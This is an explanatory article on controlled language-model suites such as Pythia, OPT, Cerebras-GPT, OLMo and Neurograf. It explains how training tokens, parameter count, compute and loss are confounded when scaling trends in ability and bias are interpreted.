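# Fixed-token and compute-optimal suites of language models: what each can show about scale and safety

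## What is a controlled model suite, and what can "scale" mean in one?

A controlled model suite is a set of language models of different sizes that one team trains with the same documented recipe and releases for other researchers to compare. Researchers use suites to study how behaviour changes with scale, such as whether larger models repeat more of their training text word for word or favour stereotyped sentences more often. The most common suites in this work are OPT, Pythia, Cerebras-GPT and OLMo. None of them is comparable to the leading commercial models of 2026, and a result from one suite may not hold for other models.

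The Pythia and Cerebras-GPT suites differ by design in how much text they use to train each size of model. Every Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens (word pieces), while the largest Cerebras-GPT model was trained on more than a hundred times as many tokens as the smallest. This difference is easy to miss because the two suites look alike on a chart with model size along the bottom, but it determines what a trend on the chart can mean.

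### Training a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, where a token is a word or part of one. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers that start at random values. In each step of training, a program runs a batch of text through the model, compares the predictions with the tokens that actually followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) used about 2.1 million tokens per step, so a run of 300 billion tokens took 143,000 steps.

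Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard definition, cross-entropy, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A loss of 1.72 on text held out of training corresponds to a typical probability of about 18% on the right token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 5.6, which is roughly the uncertainty of a fair draw among five or six tokens. Lower values are better for both measures.

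The size of each nudge depends on the learning rate, which rises and falls over a run according to a schedule. For their 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, raised it over the first 2,000 steps and then lowered it along a cosine curve that would have reached a tenth of the peak after 5.93 trillion tokens. They stopped at 5.5 trillion. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that a run reaches its lowest final loss when the learning rate stops falling at about the point where the training data run out. A copy of a model saved 20 billion tokens into a 300-billion-token run was still training at a high learning rate, so its loss will be higher than that of a model whose whole schedule was 20 billion tokens long.

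A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Biderman and colleagues saved 154 for each Pythia model, one every 1,000 steps and a denser group near the start. An epoch is one full pass through the training text. If the text runs out before training ends, designers can start a second epoch. One version of the Pythia suite used a corpus without near-duplicates, which held only 207 billion tokens, so its models went through the text about one and a half times. Counts of training tokens include the repeats.

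All of this is pretraining. Companies usually follow it with post-training, in which they train the model further on instructions, example answers and human preferences until it works as an assistant.

### The trouble with comparing commercial models

A company's small and large models rarely differ in size alone, which makes it hard to tell from them whether some unsafe behaviour grows with size. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) covers twelve models from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, and reports that they differ across and within families in architecture, reinforcement learning and the amount of training data. Architecture may differ even between a flagship and a smaller model of the same generation. If the larger model gives fewer biased answers, the reason could be its size, its data or its post-training.

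*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) examines why stronger models sometimes forecast worse. Its main comparison pooled models in which scale, post-training, architecture and data all varied together, so it could not separate their effects. To separate scale from post-training, the researchers compared Llama 3.1 at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each with and without post-training. On series that crash, larger size and post-training each raised the error at the longest forecasting horizon, and their effects compounded. Post-training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of the crash series at 70 billion parameters and in 63% at 405 billion.

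Secrecy adds to the difficulty. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) wrote in *OPT* that restricted access to large models was holding back work on robustness, bias and toxicity. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) similarly argued in *OLMo* that the makers of the most powerful models do not disclose important details of data, architecture and development that researchers need to study biases and risks.

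Good suites are still scarce. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of how well models predict human reading, notes that comparable resources barely exist outside English. Researchers therefore often use models with different architectures, data and tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens). The study trained its own suite of five models, ranging from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, all on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese.

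### Four suites, and a standard for them

Zhang and colleagues at Meta AI built OPT to roughly match the sizes and performance of GPT-3, OpenAI's closed model family. They trained all the OPT models on the same corpus of about 180 billion tokens, with a learning-rate schedule spanning 300 billion tokens.

A team led by EleutherAI, an open research group, designed Pythia for scientific study and put consistency ahead of performance. The team trained models of eight sizes on the same text in the same order.

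Dey, Gosal and colleagues at the chip maker Cerebras (*Cerebras-GPT*, 2023) trained models of seven sizes on the Pile, the public collection of English text that Pythia also uses. They trained each model on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates imply gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute.

OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, began in 2024 as two models with public data, code and training logs. The token counts, data and training stages all change in the later generations (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*; Ettinger and colleagues).

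| Suite | Year | Sizes (parameters) | Training tokens for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 2022 | 125 million to 175 billion | about 300 billion |
| Pythia | 2023 | 70 million to 12 billion | about 300 billion |
| Cerebras-GPT | 2023 | 111 million to 13 billion | about 20 per parameter (2.2 to 257 billion) |
| OLMo | 2024 | 1 and 7 billion | 2 and 2.46 trillion |
| OLMo 2 | 2025 | 7, 13 and 32 billion | 4.05, 5.6 and 6.6 trillion |
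| Olmo 3 | 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | 5.93 and 5.5 trillion, then two shorter stages |

The Pythia paper sets out three requirements for a scientific model suite and reports that no existing suite met them all. Public access means that the models and their training data are both public. Training provenance means that the training settings are documented, models of every size see the data in the same order, and researchers can link each checkpoint to the exact text the model had been trained on by then. Consistency across scale means that the models span several orders of magnitude in size and share the same design decisions, which follow common practice for large models.

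Knowing how a model was trained lets researchers run controlled experiments on it. Biderman and colleagues rewound four Pythia models to a point 21 billion tokens before the end of training, then repeated the remainder on the same text with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. They point out that many other factors would also have differed if they had compared models trained on two different corpora. To keep the suite consistent, the team used some settings that it expected to hurt the smaller models.

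OPT falls short on provenance because Biderman and colleagues count as few as two checkpoints for an OPT size. The later OLMo generations are very open, but the largest OLMo 2 model has less than five times the parameters of the smallest, well short of several orders of magnitude. None of the three requirements specifies how many tokens each size should be trained on. A suite could meet all three whether it trains every model on 300 billion tokens or on 20 tokens per parameter.

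### Four linked quantities

Parameter count, written N, can include or exclude the embeddings, which are tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers and, in many models, back again. Kaplan and colleagues exclude embeddings because the trends are cleaner without them. The counts in Pythia's model names include them, although Biderman and colleagues recommend the count without them for most analyses. The choice makes a large difference for small models. Pythia's "70 million" model has only 19 million parameters outside its embeddings, so the largest model in the suite is about 170 times its size with embeddings included and about 600 times its size without them.

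Training tokens, D, are the word pieces a model reads in training, counting repeats. The number of tokens per parameter, D/N, measures how long a model trains for its size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, states that if a model has too few parameters for its data, extra text mostly repeats patterns it cannot fully represent, and that if it has too little data for its parameters, the extra parameters stay undertrained.

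Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it by following one token. Running the token through the model costs about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Working backwards to find how each parameter should move costs about twice that, another 4N. The total is 6N per token, and over a whole run

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

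A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The formula is approximate because it omits some operations, whose number grows with the length of text the model processes at once. For Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model, it gives 5.0 × 10²¹ operations, while Dey and colleagues list 6.1 × 10²¹.

A designer can freely set only two of N, D, D/N and C. Choosing N and D fixes the ratio and the compute. Choosing the compute and the ratio likewise fixes N and D. With a budget of 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations and a ratio of 20, the formula becomes 120 × N² = 1.2 × 10²⁰, so N must be 1 billion parameters. Doubling N always changes at least two of the other quantities. It halves D/N and doubles C if D stays the same, doubles D and quadruples C if the ratio stays the same, and halves D and cuts the ratio to a quarter if C stays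 the same.

This is why "a larger model" can mean several things. Dey and colleagues measured Pythia and Cerebras-GPT models on the same held-out part of the Pile, and each suite has a step in size of about two and a half times at nearly the same place:

| | Pythia, 2.8 to 6.9 billion parameters | Cerebras-GPT, 2.7 to 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 300 billion for both | 53 to 133 billion |
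| Tokens per parameter | 107 to 43 | about 20 for both |
| Training compute | 6.1 × 10²¹ to 1.4 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²¹ to 6.3 × 10²¹ |
| Loss | 1.720 to 1.626 | 1.834 to 1.704 |

In Pythia, the larger model has more parameters than the smaller one but is trained on the same amount of data, and it uses a little over twice the compute. In Cerebras-GPT, the larger model is also trained on proportionally more data, so it uses nearly six times the compute. If some behaviour grew from the smaller model to the larger one in both suites, the two findings would have little in common beyond the increase in parameters.

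"Larger" can also mean more compute, and then parameter count may mislead. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion rather than 280 billion) and more training tokens (1.4 trillion rather than 300 billion). Chinchilla predicted text better on every part of the Pile and scored 67.6% on a test of 57 academic subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Some recent suites vary model size at fixed compute. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes one of them, Delphi, which has 81 runs across seven compute budgets. One of its checkpoints, Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026), has about one training token per parameter, compared with about 350 for the first OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model.

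A fourth meaning of scale is lower loss, which, unlike the other three, designers can't set and must measure after training. The smaller Pythia model and the larger Cerebras-GPT model in the table used almost equal compute (6.1 and 6.3 × 10²¹ operations) and reached almost equal loss (1.720 and 1.704), but the Cerebras-GPT model has more than twice the parameters and was trained on less than half as much text. The two models should therefore be similar in any behaviour that depends only on how well a model predicts text, but could differ in one that depends on parameter count or the amount of training text.

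Researchers often overlook that other quantities change with parameter count in a suite like Pythia. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) describes Pythia's models as sharing data and procedure and "varying only in parameter count", and gives this as a reason for choosing them. This common description is accurate about the training text, its order and the general architecture. But from Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model to its 2.8-billion-parameter model, tokens per parameter fall from about 214 to 107 and training compute roughly doubles, so a difference in behaviour between the two could come from any of these changes.

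## What changes with model size when every Pythia model reads 300 billion tokens?

Pythia is a fixed-token suite in which every model, whatever its size, trains on 299,892,736,000 tokens. Biderman and colleagues chose this number to match GPT-3 and OPT, so it follows a convention rather than an estimate of how much text each size needs.

The team trained each of the eight sizes, from 70M (70 million parameters) to 12B (12 billion), twice, once on the Pile and once on the version without near-duplicates. Within each set of eight models, the text is in the same order for every model. By step 65,000, for example, the smallest and largest models had both been trained on the same 136 billion tokens, so a difference in their behavior at that step can't be due to one having been trained on a document that the other hadn't.

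### Tokens per parameter

The table shows how far tokens per parameter fall across the suite. The ratios use exact parameter counts, so a few differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded sizes in the model names. The total parameter counts come from *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026), and the counts without embeddings come from Biderman and colleagues.

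| Model | All parameters | Parameters without embeddings | Tokens per parameter (all) | Tokens per parameter (without embeddings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 70.4 million | 18.9 million | 4,260 | 15,900 |
| 160M | 162 million | 85.1 million | 1,850 | 3,530 |
| 410M | 405 million | 302 million | 740 | 992 |
| 1B | 1.01 billion | 806 million | 296 | 372 |
| 1.4B | 1.41 billion | 1.21 billion | 212 | 248 |
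| 2.8B | 2.78 billion | 2.52 billion | 108 | 119 |
| 6.9B | 6.86 billion | 6.44 billion | 44 | 47 |
| 12B | 11.8 billion | 11.3 billion | 25 | 26 |

A model is overtrained if it reads more tokens than is compute-optimal for its size. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, all eight Pythia models are overtrained. The 70M model read about 213 times as many tokens as the rule calls for, and the 12B model only about a quarter more. Because overtraining decreases as model size increases, ordering Pythia results from smallest to largest model also orders them from most to least overtrained.

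The two ratio columns differ most for the smallest models because of the embeddings. Pythia models have separate embedding tables for input and output. In the 70M model, each table has about 26 million parameters, and the two together make up 73% of the model, compared with 4% in the 12B model. Counting embeddings also changes the gap between neighbouring sizes. From 70M to 160M, the total parameter count grows by a factor of 2.3, while the count without embeddings grows by a factor of 4.5.

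EleutherAI renamed the Pythia models in January 2023, which can make older papers confusing. The 70M model was previously called "19M", and the 12B model was called "13B".

### Other settings that differ by size

Several other things change with the parameter count, including the number of layers and the width. Layers are the successive stages that process the text, and width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token between stages.

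| Model | Layers | Width | Peak learning rate | Share of parameters in embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 0.00100 | 73% |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 0.00060 | 48% |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 0.00030 | 25% |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 0.00030 | 20% |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 0.00020 | 15% |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 0.00016 | 9% |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.00012 | 6% |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 0.00012 | 4% |

The peak learning rate falls about eightfold from the smallest model to the largest. The models' shape changes less regularly. The 1B model is twice as wide as the 410M model but has a third fewer layers, so a behaviour that depends on depth could weaken from the smaller to the larger even though the parameter count more than doubles.

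Biderman and colleagues trained every model in the current Pythia suite with a batch size of 2.1 million tokens. For models under a billion parameters, that is four to eight times the usual size, but they found that it caused no trouble in training. In their first release, three model sizes used batches of 4 million tokens, and the learning rate fell to zero in the two largest models but only to a tenth of its peak in the others. They retrained the whole suite to remove these differences, replaced the public models in March 2023 and reran their own analyses, whose findings held. The old models are still available as "v0", so it matters which version a study used.

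### The deduplicated copy

The Pile holds 334 billion tokens, so the standard models stopped before reading all of it. They still read some text more than once because the Pile contains near-duplicate documents. The smaller deduplicated corpus ran out at about step 98,700, and the models trained on it then read another 93 billion tokens in a second pass.

The models trained on the deduplicated corpus therefore still read a good deal of text twice. Biderman and colleagues compared scores from shortly before the second pass with scores at the end of training and saw no sign that the repetition did harm. They also found no clear benefit from deduplication for language modelling performance.

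### Small models get worse late in training

The smallest Pythia models seem unable to use all 300 billion tokens. Between step 93,000 and the end of training, accuracy on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage, fell from 21.4% to 18.5% for the 70M model and from 36.8% to 32.8% for the 160M model. Every larger model improved over the same period.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, call this decline saturation. They measured loss on 50,000 tokens from the Pile and found that it rose late in training in Pythia models of up to 410M parameters. They then fitted a curve to the models from 410M upwards and extended it to the smaller sizes. The small models' final checkpoints were on average about 8% worse than the curve predicted, and their best checkpoints about 4% worse.

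Godey and colleagues explain this by the models' width, which is the length of the list of numbers that a model's last step turns into probabilities for about 50,000 tokens. The list has 512 numbers in the 70M model, and a list that short can't produce every pattern of probabilities needed to model language. To test this, they trained new output layers on top of existing models and limited how many independent directions each layer could use. Performance began to drop below about 1,000 directions, regardless of the existing model's size. The 70M and 160M models are both narrower than that, and the 410M model is just above it.

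Part of the difference between Pythia 160M and 1B may come from the smaller model's decline late in training, which a shorter run might have avoided. A simple check for any trend that starts at the small end of the suite is whether it still holds without the two smallest sizes.

### An example: when accuracy follows word frequency

Earlier work had found that language models do better on questions about things that appear often in their training text. In one of the Pythia paper's case studies, Biderman and colleagues examined at what model size, and at what point in training, this link appears. They could do this because they knew exactly what text each checkpoint had been trained on.

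"Pythia: A Suite for Analyzing Large Language Models Across Training and Scaling" tests whether the deduplicated models answer more accurately when the terms in a question are more frequent in the training data. For arithmetic questions such as "What is 24 times 17?", frequency was the number of times the first number had appeared in the text up to each checkpoint. For trivia questions, it was the number of training sequences that mentioned all the important names in a question and its answer. The paper reports that accuracy began to correlate with frequency after about 65,000 steps, or 45% of training, in models with 2.8 billion or more parameters. The correlation was largely absent in smaller models.

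The multiplication results are the most detailed. The table shows how many percentage points higher accuracy was for the most frequent tenth of numbers than for the least frequent tenth when the prompt included four worked examples.

| Training step | 160M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
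| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The divide between the 1B and 2.8B models is clear, but when it appears in training is less clear, since the 2.8B model's accuracy gap between common and rare numbers had already reached 34 points by step 39,000. The size threshold also depends on the prompt. Without worked examples, the final gap was 42 points in the 12B model and only 4 in the 2.8B model. Models below 1B got few arithmetic answers right even with 16 examples. A model that fails on nearly every question can't show much of a gap, so some of the pattern may reflect which models can do the task at all.

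Suppose the pattern is real. It still doesn't show that size is the cause, because the 2.8B model also has 108 tokens per parameter where the 1B model has 296. A simple formula shows the problem. Let a behaviour score depend on both quantities:

score = a × log N + b × log(D/N).

When D is the same for every model, log(D/N) is a constant minus log N, so the score changes with log N at a rate of a − b. A measured rate of 10 could equally mean that only size matters (a = 10, b = 0) or that only tokens per parameter matter (a = 0, b = −10). Adding more sizes to the suite doesn't distinguish these cases, because each new model's size still determines its ratio of tokens to parameters.

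A low ratio of tokens to parameters evidently doesn't produce the effect by itself. At step 13,000, the 1B model had trained on 27 tokens per parameter, close to the 12B model's final 25, but its gap was 7.8 points, compared with 75.6 for the 12B model. However, that checkpoint had trained on only an eleventh as much text as the finished 12B model and was still at a high learning rate, so it is a poor substitute for a 1B model with a planned budget of 27 billion tokens.

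Dates read from checkpoints also need care, at least early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that Pythia's output layer reorganises between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, and that a model's internal state can hold information before its output shows it. At step 1,000, the 1B model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" rather than "are". Passing the same internal state through the finished model's output layer switched the preference to "are". The frequency effect appears much later, so this lag is unlikely to explain its date.

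### How much results vary between runs

The original suite has one run for each size and corpus. Each run depends on a random seed, a number that determines the model's starting values and how the text is shuffled into batches, so with only one run, a difference between two sizes could be partly luck. Biderman and colleagues considered repeating the runs, but estimated that 25 repeats would cost about 10 million dollars.

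van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured this for the smaller models. They added nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14M to 410M, which with the existing models makes ten runs per size and 50 in all. Larger models had higher accuracy across seeds on the easier tests. On four harder tests every size was close to guessing. Only two of the 50 runs stood out as clearly abnormal, both at 410M, and in both the training loss suddenly jumped. The late drop in accuracy also recurred across seeds at every size except 410M, so it isn't an accident of one run.

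Models that differ only in seed can have similar average accuracy while often giving different answers to the same questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared such models' individual answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa settled at about 0.5. Scores for gender bias varied widely between seeds, which the researchers attributed more to unreliable tests than to real differences between the models.

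Loss differs much more between sizes than between most seeds. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested the same 50 runs on web text from August 2026. They measured loss per byte and excluded any run more than 0.01 above the median for its size. That left 6, 9, 10, 9 and 8 of the ten runs at each size, from smallest to largest. Among those, the average loss fell by 0.07 to 0.10 with each step up in size. One run within the limit at each size is therefore enough to rank these models by loss, though four of the ten 14M runs exceeded it.

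Disagreement between models trained with different seeds shrinks only slowly as the models grow. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this disagreement by how much the loss improves when they pool the predictions of several runs. By their fit, doubling a model's size reduces disagreement by about 9%. There is very little evidence above 410M parameters. One pair of 6.9B models with different seeds, from the older v0 release, disagreed about half as much as the 14M models do, but they left this pair out of their main analysis because one of its models has no documentation.

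Variation between seeds matters most for safety measures, where the differences between model sizes may be small. If a bias score rises by two points from 2.8B to 6.9B, no public set of repeated Pythia runs can show whether a new seed would reverse the result.

### Neurograf: the same design in 2026

Developers still choose fixed-token designs. *Neurograf v1* (Rotaru, 2026) describes five Romanian language models, ranging from 160 million to 6 billion parameters, that all read the same 131 billion tokens in the same order. From the smallest model to the largest, that is 791, 224, 86, 41 and 22 tokens per parameter.

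Rotaru gives two reasons for the choice. The first, which is also why the Pythia models share their training text, is that differences between models are easier to attribute to capacity if every model reads the same material. The second, practical reason is that Neurograf is partly meant to produce small models that are cheap to run on local computers, for instance in public offices whose data can't leave the country. Such a model is trained only once, so a long training run may be worth the expense if the model then works better every time someone uses it. Overtraining is wasteful only if the aim is the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute.

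Neurograf and Pythia hold different things constant. Neurograf keeps the ratio of width to layers at 128, whereas Pythia's ranges from 43 to 142. Pythia trains every model for 143,000 steps, but Neurograf's batches grow with model size, so its smallest model trained for 500,000 steps and its largest for 62,500.

Loss fell steadily with size in Neurograf, and a smooth curve fits all five models closely. Rotaru warns against drawing strong conclusions from the fit, since the curve has three adjustable parameters and is fitted to only five points. Unlike Pythia's small models, Neurograf's smallest showed no rise in loss late in training, although it has the same width as Pythia's 160M model. This may be because it was trained on less than half as many tokens, but the language, tokenizer and learning-rate schedule also differ.

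Rotaru also tested the models on 1,000 questions from the Romanian version of *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy rose with model size, from 35.9% for the smallest model through 42.2%, 51.6% and 61.4% to 65.0% for the largest. The smallest model stopped improving early in training, and Rotaru concludes that capacity matters more than extra text for this kind of knowledge. This plateau is good evidence that more text wouldn't have raised the small model's score, but it doesn't show how the 6-billion-parameter model would score after 791 tokens per parameter, or about 4.7 trillion tokens.

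## What does OPT's shared corpus hold constant, and does loss track behaviour better than size?

Like Pythia, OPT is a fixed-token suite that trains each model on about 300 billion tokens, but it includes far larger models. Zhang and colleagues list nine models in their table but give the number as eight in their text. The shared corpus of about 180 billion tokens is mostly English and combines books, news, stories from the web, part of the Pile and a large collection of Reddit conversations. The team removed near-duplicate documents and left out some parts of the Pile, in some cases because those parts made training less stable at 1.3 billion parameters.

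| Model | Tokens per step | Steps | Tokens per parameter | Unique tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.5 million | 600,000 | 2,400 | 1,440 |
| 350M | 0.5 million | 600,000 | 857 | 514 |
| 1.3B | 1 million | 300,000 | 231 | 138 |
| 2.7B | 1 million | 300,000 | 111 | 67 |
| 6.7B | 2 million | 150,000 | 45 | 27 |
| 13B | 4 million | 75,000 | 23 | 14 |
| 30B | 4 million | 75,000 | 10 | 6 |
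| 66B | 2 million | 150,000 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 175B | 2 million | 150,000 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The ratios use the sizes in the model names, which include embeddings. The step counts are 300 billion divided by the batch size.

### A shared corpus without a shared sequence

Every OPT model was trained on the same corpus, tokenized in the same way. If the 125M model turned out to be more toxic than the 13B model, a larger share of Reddit in its training data couldn't be the reason.

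OPT's models share a corpus, but two of them may have read different text by the same point in training. Pythia fixes the data order and batch size for all its models, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe no common order for OPT, and their batches range from 0.5 to 4 million tokens. After 75,000 steps the 13B model had finished its run, while the 125M model had read only 37.5 billion tokens. Comparing the two after equal numbers of tokens is fairer, although the smaller model has by then made eight times as many updates. Outsiders can't trace these differences in detail because Meta has not released the corpus, and Biderman and colleagues found fewer than ten public checkpoints, all from the 2.7B, 6.7B and 13B models.

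The 175B run was also much less orderly than the design suggests. Hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts over two months. When the loss diverged, the team returned to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. They also tightened the limit on the size of each update early in training, and briefly tried a different optimizer, the procedure that calculates parameter updates. A jump in behaviour between 66B and 175B could therefore come from these interruptions and changes rather than from size.

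The 350M model differs in architecture from the other OPT models, so a trend across the suite is safer without it. According to its settings file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (*opt-350m / config.json*), its embeddings are 512 numbers wide, while the rest of the model is 1,024 wide. OPT models by default apply layer normalization, a step that rescales the numbers passing through the model, before each attention block, but the 350M model applies it after. This difference can matter for a study of scale because Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that normalizing first works better as models grow.

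Five OPT models, from 125M to 6.7B, each have the same number of layers, width and peak learning rate as a Pythia model (160M, 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B). The corpus, tokenizer and batch size differ. A trend that appears in both suites is therefore unlikely to depend on one particular corpus, but we still can't tell whether it comes from size or from tokens per parameter.

### From overtrained to undertrained

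Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 billion tokens is the right amount for a model with 15 billion parameters. By that rule, the six OPT models up to 13B are overtrained, the 13B only slightly, and the 30B, 66B and 175B models are undertrained. The 175B model would have needed 3.5 trillion tokens, nearly twelve times as many as it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such models may be undertrained and that more data might continue to improve them.

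The usual formula for loss, which Lourie and colleagues also use, shows what this does to a straight line through all nine sizes:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the loss that remains at any scale, and the other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too little data. Every OPT model has the same D, so only the parameter term changes. If α is one third, each tenfold increase in N cuts that term by a little more than half, so the step from 12.5 to 125 billion parameters lowers the loss by only about a fifth as much as the step from 125 million to 1.25 billion. A straight line fitted to loss against log N is therefore too shallow for the small models and too steep for the large ones. Extended far enough beyond 175B, the line would fall below E + B / D^β, the formula's lower limit on loss for models trained on 300 billion tokens.

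As OPT models get larger, they move closer to the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters until about 15 billion parameters, then further from it. If a behaviour score depended on that distance, its trend would reverse near 15 billion, and a single line fitted to all the models could be nearly flat. Fitting the two ranges separately would reveal the reversal, but the upper range has only three models, including the interrupted 175B run.

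### Reading the corpus 1.7 times

Since 300 billion tokens is about 1.7 times the size of the corpus, the models were trained on much of it twice. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues reported that, at a fixed compute budget, up to about four passes over the same text are nearly as valuable as fresh text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repetition more finely by training models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes and comparing them with models of the same size trained only on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens.

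In those experiments the extra loss from repetition followed one quantity, z:

extra loss ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) × N / U.

R is the number of passes, U the number of unique tokens and N the parameter count with embeddings. Loss is measured in bits per byte, which doesn't depend on how the text is tokenized. R and U are the same for all OPT models, so z grows in proportion to model size, from about 0.0005 at 125M to 0.65 at 175B. The formula gives practically no extra loss for the smallest model and about 0.013 bits per byte for the largest.

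That last figure extrapolates to a model nearly 500 times larger than any in the fit. OPT also used weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and reduces the harm from repeating data, while Chai and Xiong's models did not. A second set of their runs is a closer match to the 175B model, which had about one unique token per parameter. In that set, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 1 billion unique tokens kept improving until about the fourth pass through the data.

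The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the penalty for repeating data rises more than proportionally with the ratio of model size to unique data. Repetition in OPT therefore probably did little harm, and any harm fell mostly on the large models, which were already short of data.

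### Safety tests at one size

Zhang and colleagues report bias and toxicity results only for the 175B OPT model, which they compare mainly with the largest GPT-3 model. On CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences, OPT scored 69.5 and GPT-3 67.2, where higher means more bias. On StereoSet, another stereotype test, OPT scored lower than GPT-3, at 59.9 against 60.8. OPT was more likely than GPT-3 to continue a prompt with toxic text. The team suspects that the Reddit conversations in OPT's training data are the cause. This is plausible but untested, because the two models differ in their whole training corpus.

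The OPT paper's discussion of limitations refers to evaluation of "all released models at varying scales". That is accurate for the ordinary language tasks, where the paper plots results by size, but it reports no trend across sizes for bias and toxicity. Checking for one requires running those tests on the smaller models.

### Models of different sizes at the same perplexity

For *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) obtained 147 unreleased checkpoints from OPT's developers, covering the 125M, 1.3B, 6.7B, 13B, 30B and 175B models. They measured each checkpoint's perplexity on held-out text from the OPT corpus. If behaviour depends on perplexity rather than size, a small model late in training should behave like a large model that reached the same perplexity earlier.

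Loss tracked accuracy on tests better than model size did. The researchers used 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and put two worked examples before each question. Average accuracy followed nearly the same curve for all six models when plotted against perplexity. The curves separated when accuracy was plotted against compute, and smaller models beat larger ones at equal compute, except for the 125M model. Larger models were ahead when accuracy was plotted against tokens read.

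Six of the tasks are ones where ability seems to appear suddenly as models get larger. Accuracy on them climbed steeply once perplexity fell below about 8. The improvement was gradual across checkpoints, so some of the suddenness comes from looking only at finished models.

Xia and colleagues also tracked predictions for about 102,000 tokens from books. They sorted the tokens by whether perplexity on each was still falling, had levelled off or was rising after the first tenth of training. Tokens that had levelled off in the 1.3B model, mostly function words and punctuation, had also levelled off in larger models. Many that had levelled off in the 175B model were still improving in smaller ones. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports a similarly regular order of learning in more than 1,400 checkpoints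 of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models first matched the frequencies of single words, then of progressively longer word sequences.

The result closest to a safety question concerns text to which small models assign higher probability than large ones do. Such text was hard to find because larger models gave lower perplexity even to sentences with random words swapped in and to wrong answers in multiple-choice tests. Xia and colleagues therefore generated it by subtracting the 30B model's next-token probabilities from the 125M model's. The output was grammatical but often false or senseless. One example begins "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great" and describes a narrator who wakes her husband and finds that she is still asleep.

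Among finished models, perplexity on this text rose with size. This is partly by construction, since the method selects text that is probable under the 125M model but not under the 30B model. The sizes in between are better evidence, because they played no part in generating the text and still followed the same order. So did models from GPT-Neo, a separate family trained on the Pile. Early in training, perplexity on this text fell for both the 125M and 1.3B models. It later rose for the 1.3B model but not for the 125M model.

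This text is also the main exception to the paper's conclusion. Models of different sizes with equal perplexity on ordinary held-out text had different perplexities on the contrasted text, so size or the amount of training still mattered after accounting for loss. Tokens whose perplexity was rising in the 1.3B model were a smaller exception, because their perplexity followed a different path in larger models. Results for single tasks were much noisier than the average. Xia and colleagues caution that the averages may hide patterns in individual tasks, and that they tested only multiple-choice questions and models trained on one corpus.

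### Loss thresholds and abilities that seem to emerge

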